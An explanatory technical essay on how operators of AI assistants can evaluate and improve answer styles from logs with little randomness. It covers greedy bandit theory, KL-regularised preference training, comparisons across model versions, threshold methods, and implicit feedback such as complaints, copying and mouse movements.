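$u$ is the difference between the estimated weights of two styles, so the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ selects the users who would get one style rather than the other. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures the information those users provide about the weights in the direction where they provide least. If expertise is spread evenly from −1 to 1, $\lambda_0$ is 1/6. With two styles, the information about each grows in proportion to the number of users, and regret grows only with the logarithm of that number. The result also covers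 yes/no reactions that follow a logistic curve.

The condition rules out a very common kind of model, in which each style has its own base rate of approval. Suppose the system estimates that brief answers earn $0.3+0.1x$ and detailed ones $-0.2+0.1x$. Brief answers then look better for everyone, so the system stops giving detailed ones, however varied its users are. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a constant term breaks their condition. The condition also fails if two features always move together, because the system then cannot estimate their separate weights from the ratings.

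With more than two styles or without covariate diversity, they prove only that greedy learning succeeds with some probability. Their lower bound on this probability rises with the number of initial ratings and falls with more noise or more styles. An assistant has a huge number of possible styles, and many may not be best for anyone.

The theorem also assumes that users keep arriving from the same distribution. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) studies a separate learning problem with yes/no reactions, and replaces the diversity assumption there with a strictly weaker one, that the sequence of contexts does not depend on the system's earlier choices or the reactions to them. An assistant may not meet even this condition, because people who want detailed answers may leave if it gives brief ones, and the remaining users will then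 be less varied.

### Why linearity does much of the work

After the system in the example swaps the styles, it stops giving detailed answers to novices, so its later log has no overlap. It can still predict that a novice at −0.8 would rate a detailed answer −0.4, because it assumes that the line through the experts' ratings continues straight past zero.

Suppose instead that both novices and experts like detail, so that users rate detailed answers $0.5|x|$ and still rate brief ones $-0.3x$. Detailed answers are now better for everyone except users at exactly zero, who are indifferent. A system that starts by giving detailed answers only to experts will estimate a weight of 0.5 for detail and −0.3 for brevity. These estimates fit its ratings perfectly, so it keeps giving brief answers to novices. A novice at −0.8 rates those answers 0.24 but would have rated detailed ones 0.4. A system that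 starts by giving detailed answers only to novices will estimate −0.5 for detail and −0.3 for brevity. These estimates also fit its ratings perfectly, so it keeps giving brief answers to experts. The users are as varied as before, but neither system collects the ratings that would show its estimate for detail is wrong.

A straight line has few parameters, so ratings from one group of users determine what the model predicts for another. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy learning appears to need both varied users and a reward formula with a limited number of parameters.

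Operators usually predict reactions with neural networks, which can fit many kinds of relationships. A network may extrapolate correctly from experts to novices, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The reward models in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment did little better than guessing on combinations missing from their training data.

### Small differences between answers

*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that much smaller variation can be enough, again with linear rewards. In the paper's model, an adversary who knows the whole history chooses each available option's features to make learning as hard as possible, and then a little random noise shifts them.

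If a single set of weights applies to all options, a greedy learner needs no initial data. Every rating provides information about the same weights, whichever option the learner chose. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If each option has its own weights, the learner needs some initial ratings of every option. The number required depends on the noise and on how strongly the features affect rewards, but not on how long learning will continue. Without these ratings, there are problems on which regret grows in proportion to time with constant probability, because a learner finds out nothing about the weights of an option it never chooses.

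The version with shared weights resembles an assistant that scores every candidate answer by the same qualities, such as length and warmth. Even answers in the same style differ slightly in length, and an operator might learn from these differences, but the bound is very sensitive to their size. With a tenth as much noise, the bound on regret is 100 times as large, and the assistant needs 10,000 times as many conversations for the same guarantee on average regret. The noise also has to affect every feature independently. If an assistant's answers differ in length but never in the values they express, those differences provide no information about users' values.

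Experiments on machine translation come closest to testing this idea with text. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) analyses how a new system can learn from the log of an old one that always gave its top translation. The simplest training objective multiplies the reward of each logged translation by the probability that the new system would produce it, and averages the results. This objective is flawed because raising the probability of any logged translation with a positive reward improves the score, even if the translation is poor. A system can therefore reach the maximum by copying the old system.

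Dividing by the sum of the probabilities removes this flaw, but the new system can then maximize the objective by avoiding every logged translation except one with the highest reward. The objective doesn't control which translations replace the ones it avoids, and they may be worse. Adding a reward model that scores all possible translations, including those missing from the log, fixes this.

Lawrence and colleagues tested a system trained on other material on translating German TED talks. It scored 22.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 25.6 for a system trained on material from the target domain. The best method raised the score by 2.02 points using a log without randomness and by 2.09 using one with randomness, so randomness made almost no difference here. The researchers mention variation among the input sentences as a possible reason for this,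 but do not analyse it.

This is good evidence that a log without randomness can still improve a text generator, but the feedback was much easier to learn from than users' reactions. The researchers used a linear model and simulated the feedback by comparing each translation with a reference, which gave every output a consistent and finely graded score. An assistant's users, by contrast, disagree with one another, and most give no rating.

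### A test for when to start experimenting

An operator may not know in advance whether its users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and begins experimenting only if a test finds too little variation. After an initial period, it computes a matrix for each style from the features of the users who received that style:

$$\hat\Sigma_{i,t}=\sum_{s\le t:\;a_s=i}x_sx_s^\top$$

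If the smallest eigenvalue of any of these matrices is below $\lambda_0t/4$, the algorithm switches permanently to a standard method that experiments. With expertise as the only feature, each style's matrix is the sum of $x^2$ over the users who got that style. If $\lambda_0$ is 1/6, the threshold after 1,200 users is 50. A style given to half of these users, spread evenly over their half of the scale, would have a sum of about 200 and would not trigger the switch. A style given to only 30 users would have a sum of at most 30 and would trigger it.

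The test uses only the record of who received which style, so an operator can run it on a log with few ratings. Greedy-First has logarithmic regret whether or not covariate diversity holds, and with two styles and sufficiently varied users it will probably never experiment. But the proof requires linear rewards. In the example where both novices and experts like detail, the system keeps giving each style to half of the users, so it passes the test while repeating the same mistake.

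Greedy-First is also certain to switch to deliberate experiments if one style is worse than another for every user. A successful learner must use the worse style less and less often, so it cannot gather information about that style fast enough to pass the test. Bastani and colleagues consider this useful because the operator can then decide whether to test the neglected style or drop it. An assistant with many candidate styles would probably fail the test early and often.

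The simulations used two options and three features over 10,000 rounds. When users were sufficiently varied, Greedy-First never switched to deliberate experiments in 1,000 runs. With a constant term added, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another. The purely greedy algorithm succeeded in a significant fraction of runs in both settings, but its average performance was very poor. Greedy-First had the lowest regret because it experimented only in runs where experiments seemed necessary.

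Greedy learning also does well on many real datasets. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, in which greedy learning beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. In their own tests on four medical datasets, greedy learning had the lowest regret, or tied for the lowest, on three and got stuck on the fourth.

One of the greedy algorithm's successes was on records of patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The algorithm had to choose a low, medium or high dose, and the high dose was right for very few patients. It never chose the high dose, but it still made the fewest mistakes over the length of the dataset. Greedy-First started experimenting because the high dose was getting too little data, and this increased its regret. The researchers expect that the exploring algorithms would have overtaken the greedy one with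 more patients. An algorithm can therefore have low regret without ever learning what a small group needs. An assistant could likewise earn high overall approval without ever trying the kind of answer that a small minority of its users would prefer.

### Preference training near a reference model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a method that trains on comparisons without adding a bonus for uncertain answers. They prove that its regret still grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The method works because of KL regularisation, which keeps the new model close to the reference model.

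Wu and colleagues use $\eta=1/\beta$, so a larger $\eta$ means a lighter penalty. As before, the best policy $\pi_f$ under a reward function $f$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{\eta f(x,a)}/Z(x)$. If $f$ lies between 0 and 1, then $e^{\eta f(x,a)}$ and its average $Z(x)$ both lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, so

$$e^{-\eta}\le\frac{\pi_f(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le e^{\eta}$$

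Every policy that could be optimal can therefore give every answer that the reference model can, with a probability within a factor of $e^\eta$ of the reference model's. Without regularisation, the best policy could always give a single answer, and this bound would not hold.

The algorithm starts with the reference model as its current policy and repeats these steps:

1. Take a new prompt, and draw one answer from the current policy and another from the reference model.
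2. Record which of the two the user prefers.
3. Fit a preference model to all comparisons so far.
4. Compute the best regularised policy under the fitted model, and use it as the current policy in the next round.

Wu and colleagues call this greedy because it treats the fitted model as correct, but it still draws both answers at random rather than always giving the highest-ranked one. One of the two answers always comes from the reference model, so the variation in half of the answers never shrinks, however much the current policy changes. The reference model's answers are sufficient for learning because the ratio is bounded. If the fitted model is accurate on pairs of these answers, its errors on the answers of any candidate policy are also limited, up to factors that depend on $\eta$.

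In the theorems, regret after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate preference models, $d$ measures how complex that set is, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The true preferences must match one of the candidates, but they need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The factor $e^\eta$ grows quickly as the penalty becomes lighter. The table shows the highest probability that the regularised optimum could assign to an answer with a reward of 1 if all other answers had a reward of 0.

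| Probability in the reference model | Limit at $\eta=1$ | Limit at $\eta=5$ | Limit at $\eta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00027% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

At $\eta=5$, if the reference model gives an answer once in a million draws, the regularised optimum gives it at most about 1.5 times in ten thousand, even if users like nothing else. The theorem measures regret against this optimum, not against the answers users would like best. Suppose users would give the one-in-a-million answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0.5. Always giving it would raise the average reward from 0.5 to 1. But a system that never learns this preference and keeps the reference model has a regret of less than two millionths of a point per prompt.

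A lighter penalty lets rare answers become common but weakens the guarantee. Developers typically use $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to $\eta$ between 10 and 100. The factor $e^\eta$ is then between 22,000 and about $10^{43}$, so near the upper end the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of comparisons. Lower bounds on learning from poorly covered answers contain a similar exponential factor. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with a bonus for uncertainty. The simulations used six possible answers and $\eta=1$, which prevents any answer from becoming more than 2.7 times as likely as in the reference model.

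A company could use this algorithm in a training stage where people compare pairs of answers. An assistant that shows one answer per prompt doesn't produce the comparisons the algorithm needs. An operator who did show pairs would have to give each user an answer from the older reference model. The theorem's regret counts only the current policy's answers, so it leaves out any loss from showing the reference model's answers. The proof also relies on a link between the two policies, which lowering the temperature would break.

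Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for existing logs of comparisons, but the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to a coefficient that measures how poorly the log covers pairs of answers from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives detailed answers 10% of the time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.2 reduces this to one in 59,050 in the log. A pair of detailed answers is then about 35 million times rarer in the log than in the reference model's output. If the system always gave the same answer, the coefficient would be infinite.

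### Model versions as natural experiments

An operator's log often covers several versions of an assistant, and this can create overlap even if each version always gave the same kind of answer to the same kind of user. To prove that evaluation can be impossible, Langford and colleagues used an example in which novices always got brief answers and programmers always got detailed ones. If the operator had alternated this policy with its opposite, both groups would have received both kinds of answer.

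Their positive result treats the choice of version as the action. The choice may follow a fixed schedule or depend on past events, but it must not depend on the current user or prompt. Let $a_t$ be the version that handled conversation $t$, $r_t$ the reaction, and $T_a$ the number of conversations that version $a$ handled. To evaluate a rule $h$ that assigns each kind of user to a version, the analyst computes

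$$\hat V(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t\,\mathbf 1\{h(x_t)=a_t\}}{T_{a_t}}$$

Suppose each of two versions handled 500,000 conversations, half of them with novices and half with programmers, with these approval rates:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 65% |
| Programmers | 70% | 60% |

Version 1 averages 60% approval and version 2 averages 62.5%. For a rule that gives novices version 2 and programmers version 1, the matching logs contain 162,500 approvals from novices and 175,000 from programmers. Dividing each count by 500,000 and adding the results gives 67.5%, so the operator can evaluate a combination that it has never deployed.

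With $k$ versions and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most

$$\sum_{a=1}^{k}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2kT/\delta)}{T_a}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, this gives an error of at most 1.7 percentage points with 95% probability.

The theorem assumes that contexts and potential reactions come from the same distribution throughout. This may be roughly true if the operator alternates the versions every hour. But operators usually replace one version with the next, so anything else that changes around the same time can distort the comparison. Students may leave for the summer, a competitor may raise users' expectations, or a redesigned page may make the thumbs-down button easier to find. The operator may also make the assistant faster or cheaper on the day it releases the new version.

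Suppose version 2 raises approval by 2 points, but unrelated changes lower it by 3 points over the same period. Version 2 will appear 1 point worse. Collecting more conversations from the same two periods will not correct this error. If the mix of users changed in ways that the log records, the analyst can compare the versions within each kind of user. A change in tastes or expectations is harder to correct for, because it affects how the same person reacts to the same answer.

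The versions can also change who is in the log. If many users who dislike brief answers leave while version 1 is running, version 2's ratings will come mostly from the people who stayed. Long-standing users may react to the novelty of a new version, and their first reactions may not last. When users can pick their version, the choice is no longer independent of the context. A staged release, in which both versions run at once for randomly chosen users, avoids most of these problems.

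Even a perfect comparison covers only what the versions did differently, and it cannot separate the effects of changes that arrived together.

### Cases near a threshold

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that works even when a single policy never varies. It uses cases near the boundary where the policy switches from one action to another. Suppose an assistant computes an expertise score for each user and gives detailed answers to those who score at least 0.5. Users at 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same but get different answers, so comparing their reactions shows the effect of detail for users near the threshold.

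To find such cases, Narita and colleagues average the policy's choices over a small region around each user's features. Far from the threshold, everyone nearby gets the same answer, so the average is 0 or 1. At the threshold, about half of the region gets each answer, so the average is about 0.5. The analyst can estimate the difference between the two answers from users whose average lies strictly between 0 and 1.

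The method requires reactions to change continuously at the boundary. This is a weaker assumption than a known limit on how fast they can change, but it applies only right next to the threshold. To evaluate a policy for everyone, the method also assumes that the difference between two answers is the same for all users. Suppose that users near 0.5 approve of detailed answers 6 points more often than brief ones, and that overall approval is 70%. If a new policy would give detailed answers to another 20% of users, its estimated value is

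$$0.70+0.20\times0.06=0.712$$

If the effect of detail varies between users, the 6-point estimate applies only to users near the threshold. It may still help an operator decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but not whether to give detailed answers to complete novices. An operator who chose the threshold because experts and novices want different things already doubts that the effect is the same for everyone.

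Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon. They estimated that offering coupons to more customers would increase revenue by more than the coupons cost.

Some parts of an assistant have thresholds of this kind. For example, an operator might send a question to a slower model when its difficulty score is high enough, or add a warning when a risk score passes some limit. The analyst must be able to recompute the policy's choice for slightly different inputs, which an operator can do with its own software. The features must also be continuous numbers, so the method does not apply directly to the wording of a prompt. Nor does it apply when an assistant gives everyone two-sentence answers, because there is no threshold at which detailed answers begin.

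### Randomness in users' clicks

The click-based method in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses variation in users' clicks to evaluate a new order of the same ranked items. An analyst has to estimate from the log how likely users are to click each item under the old order and under the new one. The method uses the ratio of these two estimates, so overestimating both by 10% does not affect the result. But a fixed system always shows the same order in a given context, so the log contains no clicks on the new order in that context, and the analyst has to predict them from other contexts in which the items appeared in different positions. The method therefore still requires extrapolating how people click, though not how much they value what they find.

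The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on logs from a video app, with simulated clicks. On the simulated data, its errors were much lower than those of methods that rely on a random logging policy. On the video data, where both the old and new policies were completely fixed, it was more accurate than the alternatives, but some bias remained because some items had no chance of a click under the old policy's order.

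An assistant that gives one main answer could use this method only for lists it shows alongside that answer, such as suggested follow-up questions or search results. If it suggests five follow-up questions and each gets some clicks, those clicks and users' later reactions can help the operator choose a better order.

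## What users' own requests and complaints reveal

Ratings and clicks record reactions to what the assistant showed, but users can also type whatever they like. If users of the two-sentence assistant write that they want a fuller explanation, the log contains evidence about long answers even though the assistant has never given one. Such feedback can show that some users want something different, but the operator can't tell how many without also knowing how likely such users are to ask.

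### What each signal shows about a missing answer

| What the user does | What it shows about other answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change, such as more detail | The direction in which this user expects an improvement | Whether the user would like the result, and what silent users want |
| Corrects a mistake | What the answer should have contained | How much the mistake matters to others |
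| Rephrases the question | The answer missed something | Whether the answer or the question was at fault |
| Complains without explaining | Some other answer would be better | Which one |
| Edits the answer | A version this user prefers | Bigger improvements that were too much work |
| Regenerates the answer | The user hopes another attempt will be better | Answers the model hardly ever gives |
| Leaves | Nothing definite | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |
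| States a standing preference | What this user expects to like across many questions | What users who state none would like |

An edit comes closest to a logged comparison, because the user has written the alternative. But people edit only when the improvement is worth the effort. If $a$ is the original answer, $a'$ the edited one and $c$ the cost of editing, the log contains the pair only when

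$$r(x,a')-r(x,a)>c$$

Users whose preference for detail is too mild to justify typing a message also don't show up in requests and complaints, however many such users there are.

### How often people volunteer feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labels every user turn after the first in 108 conversations. Seventy-four are from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a site where people compare models, and 34 are from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. A turn counted as feedback if it praised the previous answer, rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for missing information. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second turns contained feedback, as did 30 of the 34 in WildChat. From the fifth turn onwards, 109 of 111 turns did.

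These rates are far higher than the roughly 8% found in the Google coding assistant's logs, partly because the definition of feedback is broader and partly because of how the conversations were chosen. An earlier study had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations, and every conversation in both groups had at least two user turns, which excludes anyone who read one answer and left.

Most of the feedback was negative. Praise was rarer and hard to rely on, because the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the model for complying with a request it should have refused. Feedback was also difficult to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it, though newer models would probably find more.

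### What training on feedback achieves

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a complaint's content can improve a model. They took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned smaller models on sets of 20,000 new answers. The table shows the results for one of these models, Vicuna-7B, using WildChat logs.

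| Training data | Score on MT-Bench | Score on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers revised using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on complaints helped most on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, it left the model worse than before. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

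Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that the usual evaluations understate the value of feedback. They took 1,000 pieces of real negative feedback and had two models revise the criticised answers, with and without seeing the feedback. Seeing it raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, a judge model comparing the two revisions chose that one just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

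In a second test, the researchers planted errors in good answers and varied how much the feedback explained. Telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong raised its correction rate by about 10 percentage points, pointing out the problem raised it by 17, and explaining the solution raised it by 32. A sentence from a user can therefore be much more useful than a thumbs-down.

The figures for real feedback are less certain than those for planted errors. Human annotators agreed well with the automatic check on whether a revision had fixed a planted error (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly on whether it had fixed a real issue (0.24). The check also measures whether the revision did what this user wanted, which clearly favors a model that has read the request. The experiment is good evidence that requests contain information about the user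 that the model otherwise lacks. It involved no training, so it doesn't show whether the same information improves answers for other people.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) did train on such feedback in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, using a system called UNO. It discards conversations in which the user wrote nothing after the first answer. It extracts rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style", from the rest and revises the original answers to follow them. It then groups similar conversations and compares the users' rules with those the model predicts from the question alone. If the two sets are similar, UNO trains an add-on module to give the revised answers directly. If they differ a lot, or if that module performs poorly, UNO trains a critic to predict users' objections to a draft, which the original model then revises accordingly.

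Across four groups of tasks, UNO raised normalised scores by 0.8 to 3.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 0.8 to 6.1 points for Microsoft's phi-4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same revised answers made the models worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The benchmark's users were simulated. UNO also did better than the alternatives with 1,200 real logs, although a reward model scored the results.

The design responds to what Wang and colleagues call the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". When feedback differs greatly from the model's predictions, users may want something the model has not learned, or the feedback may be noise, and they argue that a system improving itself cannot tell which. UNO therefore lets feedback change its answers directly only where the model could have largely predicted that feedback. This protects it from noise but also makes it rely least on evidence of surprising preferences.

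### 150 requests from 10,000 users

An operator who receives a request also has to decide whether it should affect other users' answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to every user who asks the same question, and 47.9% of the feedback was classified that way. Everyone benefits when a user corrects a wrong date, but when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, other users may not want the change. The best default for a request like the vegan recipe depends on how many people share the preference.

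Suppose 150 of the two-sentence assistant's 10,000 users ask for more detail, and that only people who want more detail ask for it. Let $w$ be the share of users who want it and $s$ the share of those users who ask. The log determines only their product:

$$w\times s=\frac{150}{10{,}000}=0.015$$

Many combinations fit:

| Users who want more detail | Share of them who ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | All of them |
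| 15% | 1 in 10 |
| 30% | 1 in 20 |
| 100% | 1 in 67 |

Brief answers suit almost everyone in the first case, but in the third, the assistant isn't giving 3,000 people what they want. A larger log would not separate the two factors. From the requests alone, we can conclude only that at least 1.5% of users want more detail.

Outside knowledge of the asking rate can narrow the range. If the operator knew that between 3% and 10% of people who want more detail ask for it, the share who want it would lie between 15% and 50%. Rates for other kinds of feedback are a poor substitute. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of only 1–3% for users who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but people may ask for detail more or less readily than they rate. The operator could measure the asking rate by asking a random sample of users whether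 they want more detail, but that would require new evidence beyond what people volunteer.

Comparing groups raises the same problem. If 2% of programmers and 1% of novices ask for more detail, programmers may be twice as likely to want it, or those who want it may be twice as likely to ask. The comparison is informative if users who want more detail are equally likely to ask for it in both groups. Interpreting a trend requires a similar assumption, that users' willingness to ask stays the same over time. If requests fall from 150 to 100 after an update, users may be happier with the new answers, or they may have learned that asking achieves nothing.

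Granting requests for detail reveals little about the users who didn't ask. Suppose the assistant gives detailed answers to the 150 people who asked, and 135 of them approve. The log now has overlap in conversations where the user asked for detail, but not in the others. The people who asked probably wanted detail more than most, so their 90% approval rate can't be used as an estimate for everyone else. Even if those 150 would have reacted the same way without asking, approval of detailed answers among all 10,000 users could be anywhere from 1.35% to 99.85%.

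People also can't ask for what they don't know exists, so volunteered feedback reveals most about alternatives that users can already imagine. Most users know that an answer could be longer, but a student who has only ever received full solutions may never think to ask for guiding questions instead. If no students ask for them, any number of students might still benefit from them.

### Silence, copying and mouse movements

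Silence is ambiguous for the same reason. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study actions such as copying an answer, which people perform without meaning to give feedback. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it ($Y^*=1$) and is also disposed to act ($T=1$), so the log records

$$Y=Y^*\times T$$

Suppose users copy 18% of answers. They might like 60% of answers and copy 30% of those, which means they liked about half of the answers they didn't copy. Or they might like 20% and copy 90% of those, which means they liked only about 2% of the answers they didn't copy. How often people copy answers they like also varies with the task. In the researchers' example, people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a casual reply they enjoy. An operator who treated every uncopied answer as a failure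 would wrongly conclude that people dislike casual conversation.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates both the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that the user acts. They prove that its training objective is unbiased if it assigns the right probabilities to the possible reasons a user did not act. But the log does not determine those probabilities, because the likelihood of the data depends only on the product of the two chances. Separating the two chances therefore requires further assumptions, including those built into the model.

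In the experiments, the method predicted preferences much better than treating silence as dislike did. On one dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 55%. The researchers simulated the silences from datasets with known preferences, so they could check the estimates against those preferences. An operator with only a log of copies could not run that check.

Chang and colleagues looked for a signal that even silent users produce. They recruited 59 crowd workers, who asked language models 1,336 questions on topics of their choice. A website recorded each worker's mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking on the screen. In about half of the tasks, workers compared two answers side by side.

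A reward model that used only the text correctly predicted a worker's preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was right 64% of the time. Adding only mouse movements gave 63%, so most of the improvement doesn't require a camera. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read further into them.

The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. On a 10-point scale scored by GPT-4.1 mini, the average gain was 0.12 points with predictions from text, 0.35 with predictions that included mouse movements but not eye movements, and 0.11 with the workers' stated choices. Unlike the stated choices, the predictions came with confidence levels, which let training give more weight to the clearer cases. The larger gain therefore does not mean that mouse movements reveal preferences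 better than the workers' own choices do.

Mouse movements can substitute for missing ratings, but only for answers that users have seen. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that each round of training requires showing users the new answers. The signal would also be weak for the two-sentence assistant, because mouse and eye positions were only weakly correlated for short answers. They were strongly correlated for longer answers, which people had to scroll through.

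### Tastes that adapt to what people are shown

So far, we have assumed that each user has a fixed reaction to each answer, which the operator could observe by offering that answer. If tastes adapt, the reaction also depends on the answers the user has received before. With this history written as $h$, user $i$'s potential reaction to answer $a$ becomes $Y_i(a,h)$, and an experiment measures it only for the histories that its users actually have.

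Suppose 65% of users approve of brief answers, whatever style they are used to. Among people used to a mixture of styles, 75% would approve of detailed answers, but after a year of brief answers only 55% would, because longer ones now look padded. A perfectly randomised test at the end of that year would favour brief answers by 10 points. The test would correctly measure how current users react, but the operator would be wrong to conclude that brief answers had been the better choice from the start. A year of brief answers could also have the opposite effect and make people more eager for detailed ones.

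Researchers have long examined a related worry about recommender systems, that showing people more of what they already like entrenches their opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, as well as studies with opposing findings, and notes that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. The comparison with assistants is imperfect, because recommender systems adjust to each person, while developers mostly train language models on the preferences of all users together. Any narrowing of opinions might therefore affect all users together instead of dividing them into camps.

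Qiu and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. In their mathematical model, one assistant and $N-1$ people repeatedly estimate an unknown number. People make their own noisy observations and also learn from the assistant, which in turn learns from them. Each person treats the assistant's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own earlier opinion. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the assistant gives to each person's opinion and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the assistant's. The group becomes confident in a false value if

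$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each round trip then multiplies the weight of old opinions by four, so early errors soon outweigh new observations. The researchers note that people may trust the assistant less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent information would counteract this. The model concerns beliefs about a fact, so it shows how a feedback loop could reduce the variety of opinions, but not how quickly people get used to a style of answer.

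They analysed a year of real conversations from WildChat, more than 800,000 in total, and measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. They also followed the most active 1% of users across these updates. All six diversity measures showed a decline, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

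These results are weak evidence that preferences adapt, because people's messages show what they used the assistant for, and that can change while the answers they like stay the same. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity dropped after the updates. They suggest that AI companies could test the effect with randomised experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could test it with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

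## Ways to vary answers safely and what they cost

If users never ask for anything different, the operator can only guess what they would like. To find out, the operator can give some of them a different answer, show them two answers, or ask them what they prefer. None of these requires giving anyone a harmful answer, but each has a drawback.

### Random choice among vetted answers

The operator first decides which answers are acceptable, and the system then picks one of them at random. For a question about a tax form, the candidates might be a brief answer, a detailed one and one built around a worked example, all of which have passed the same accuracy and safety checks. A single model can write all three if the prompt asks for different answers. The system usually gives the answer that currently looks best, gives each of the others with a small probability, and records the probability of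 the answer it gave.

The operator has to store the propensity that applied after vetting. Suppose a model drafts a brief answer with probability 0.7, a detailed one with probability 0.2, and one that fails the safety check with probability 0.1. If the system draws again after a failure, users get a detailed answer with probability 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. An operator who stores 0.2 will give each detailed record a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 instead of 4.5, and will overestimate approval of detailed answers by 11%.

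With correct propensities, the log identifies the average reaction to every vetted answer in each context where it could have appeared, and therefore the value of any policy that chooses among those answers. It doesn't identify reactions to the excluded answers. This doesn't matter for nerve agent instructions, but safety checks also block harmless answers by mistake. If a check blocks frank answers about medication doses, randomising among the remaining answers can't show whether users would have valued the frank ones. If a looser policy would give blocked answers in 3% of conversations, its approval rate remains uncertain by 3 percentage points.

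Operators can also vet answers by setting a limit on risk instead of listing permitted answers. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy the operator knows is safe and moves part of the way towards one optimised for reward. The operator chooses an acceptable risk of breaking a constraint, such as a ban on false claims in answers to medical questions. The method uses data from the safe policy to calculate how far it can move, then rejects some of the optimised policy's drafts to stay within the limit. It requires no assumptions about the form of the reward or the constraint.

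### A budget for a million conversations

Suppose 80% of users approve of the usual answer, and the operator gives an alternative in 1% of a million conversations. If 75% of users approve of the alternative, each of those conversations loses 0.05 approvals on average, and the total cost is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.05=500\text{ approvals}$$

The usual answer would have earned 800,000 approvals, so the experiment gives up about 0.06% of them. The standard error of the alternative's approval rate is

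$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0043$$

or 0.43 percentage points. If the operator divides the same 10,000 conversations among ten alternatives that are equally good, the cost is still 500 approvals, but each alternative gets only 1,000 conversations.

| | One alternative | Ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals lost | 500 | 500 |
| Conversations per alternative | 10,000 | 1,000 |
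| Standard error if every user reacts | 0.43 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error if 0.6% of users react | 5.6 points | 18 points |

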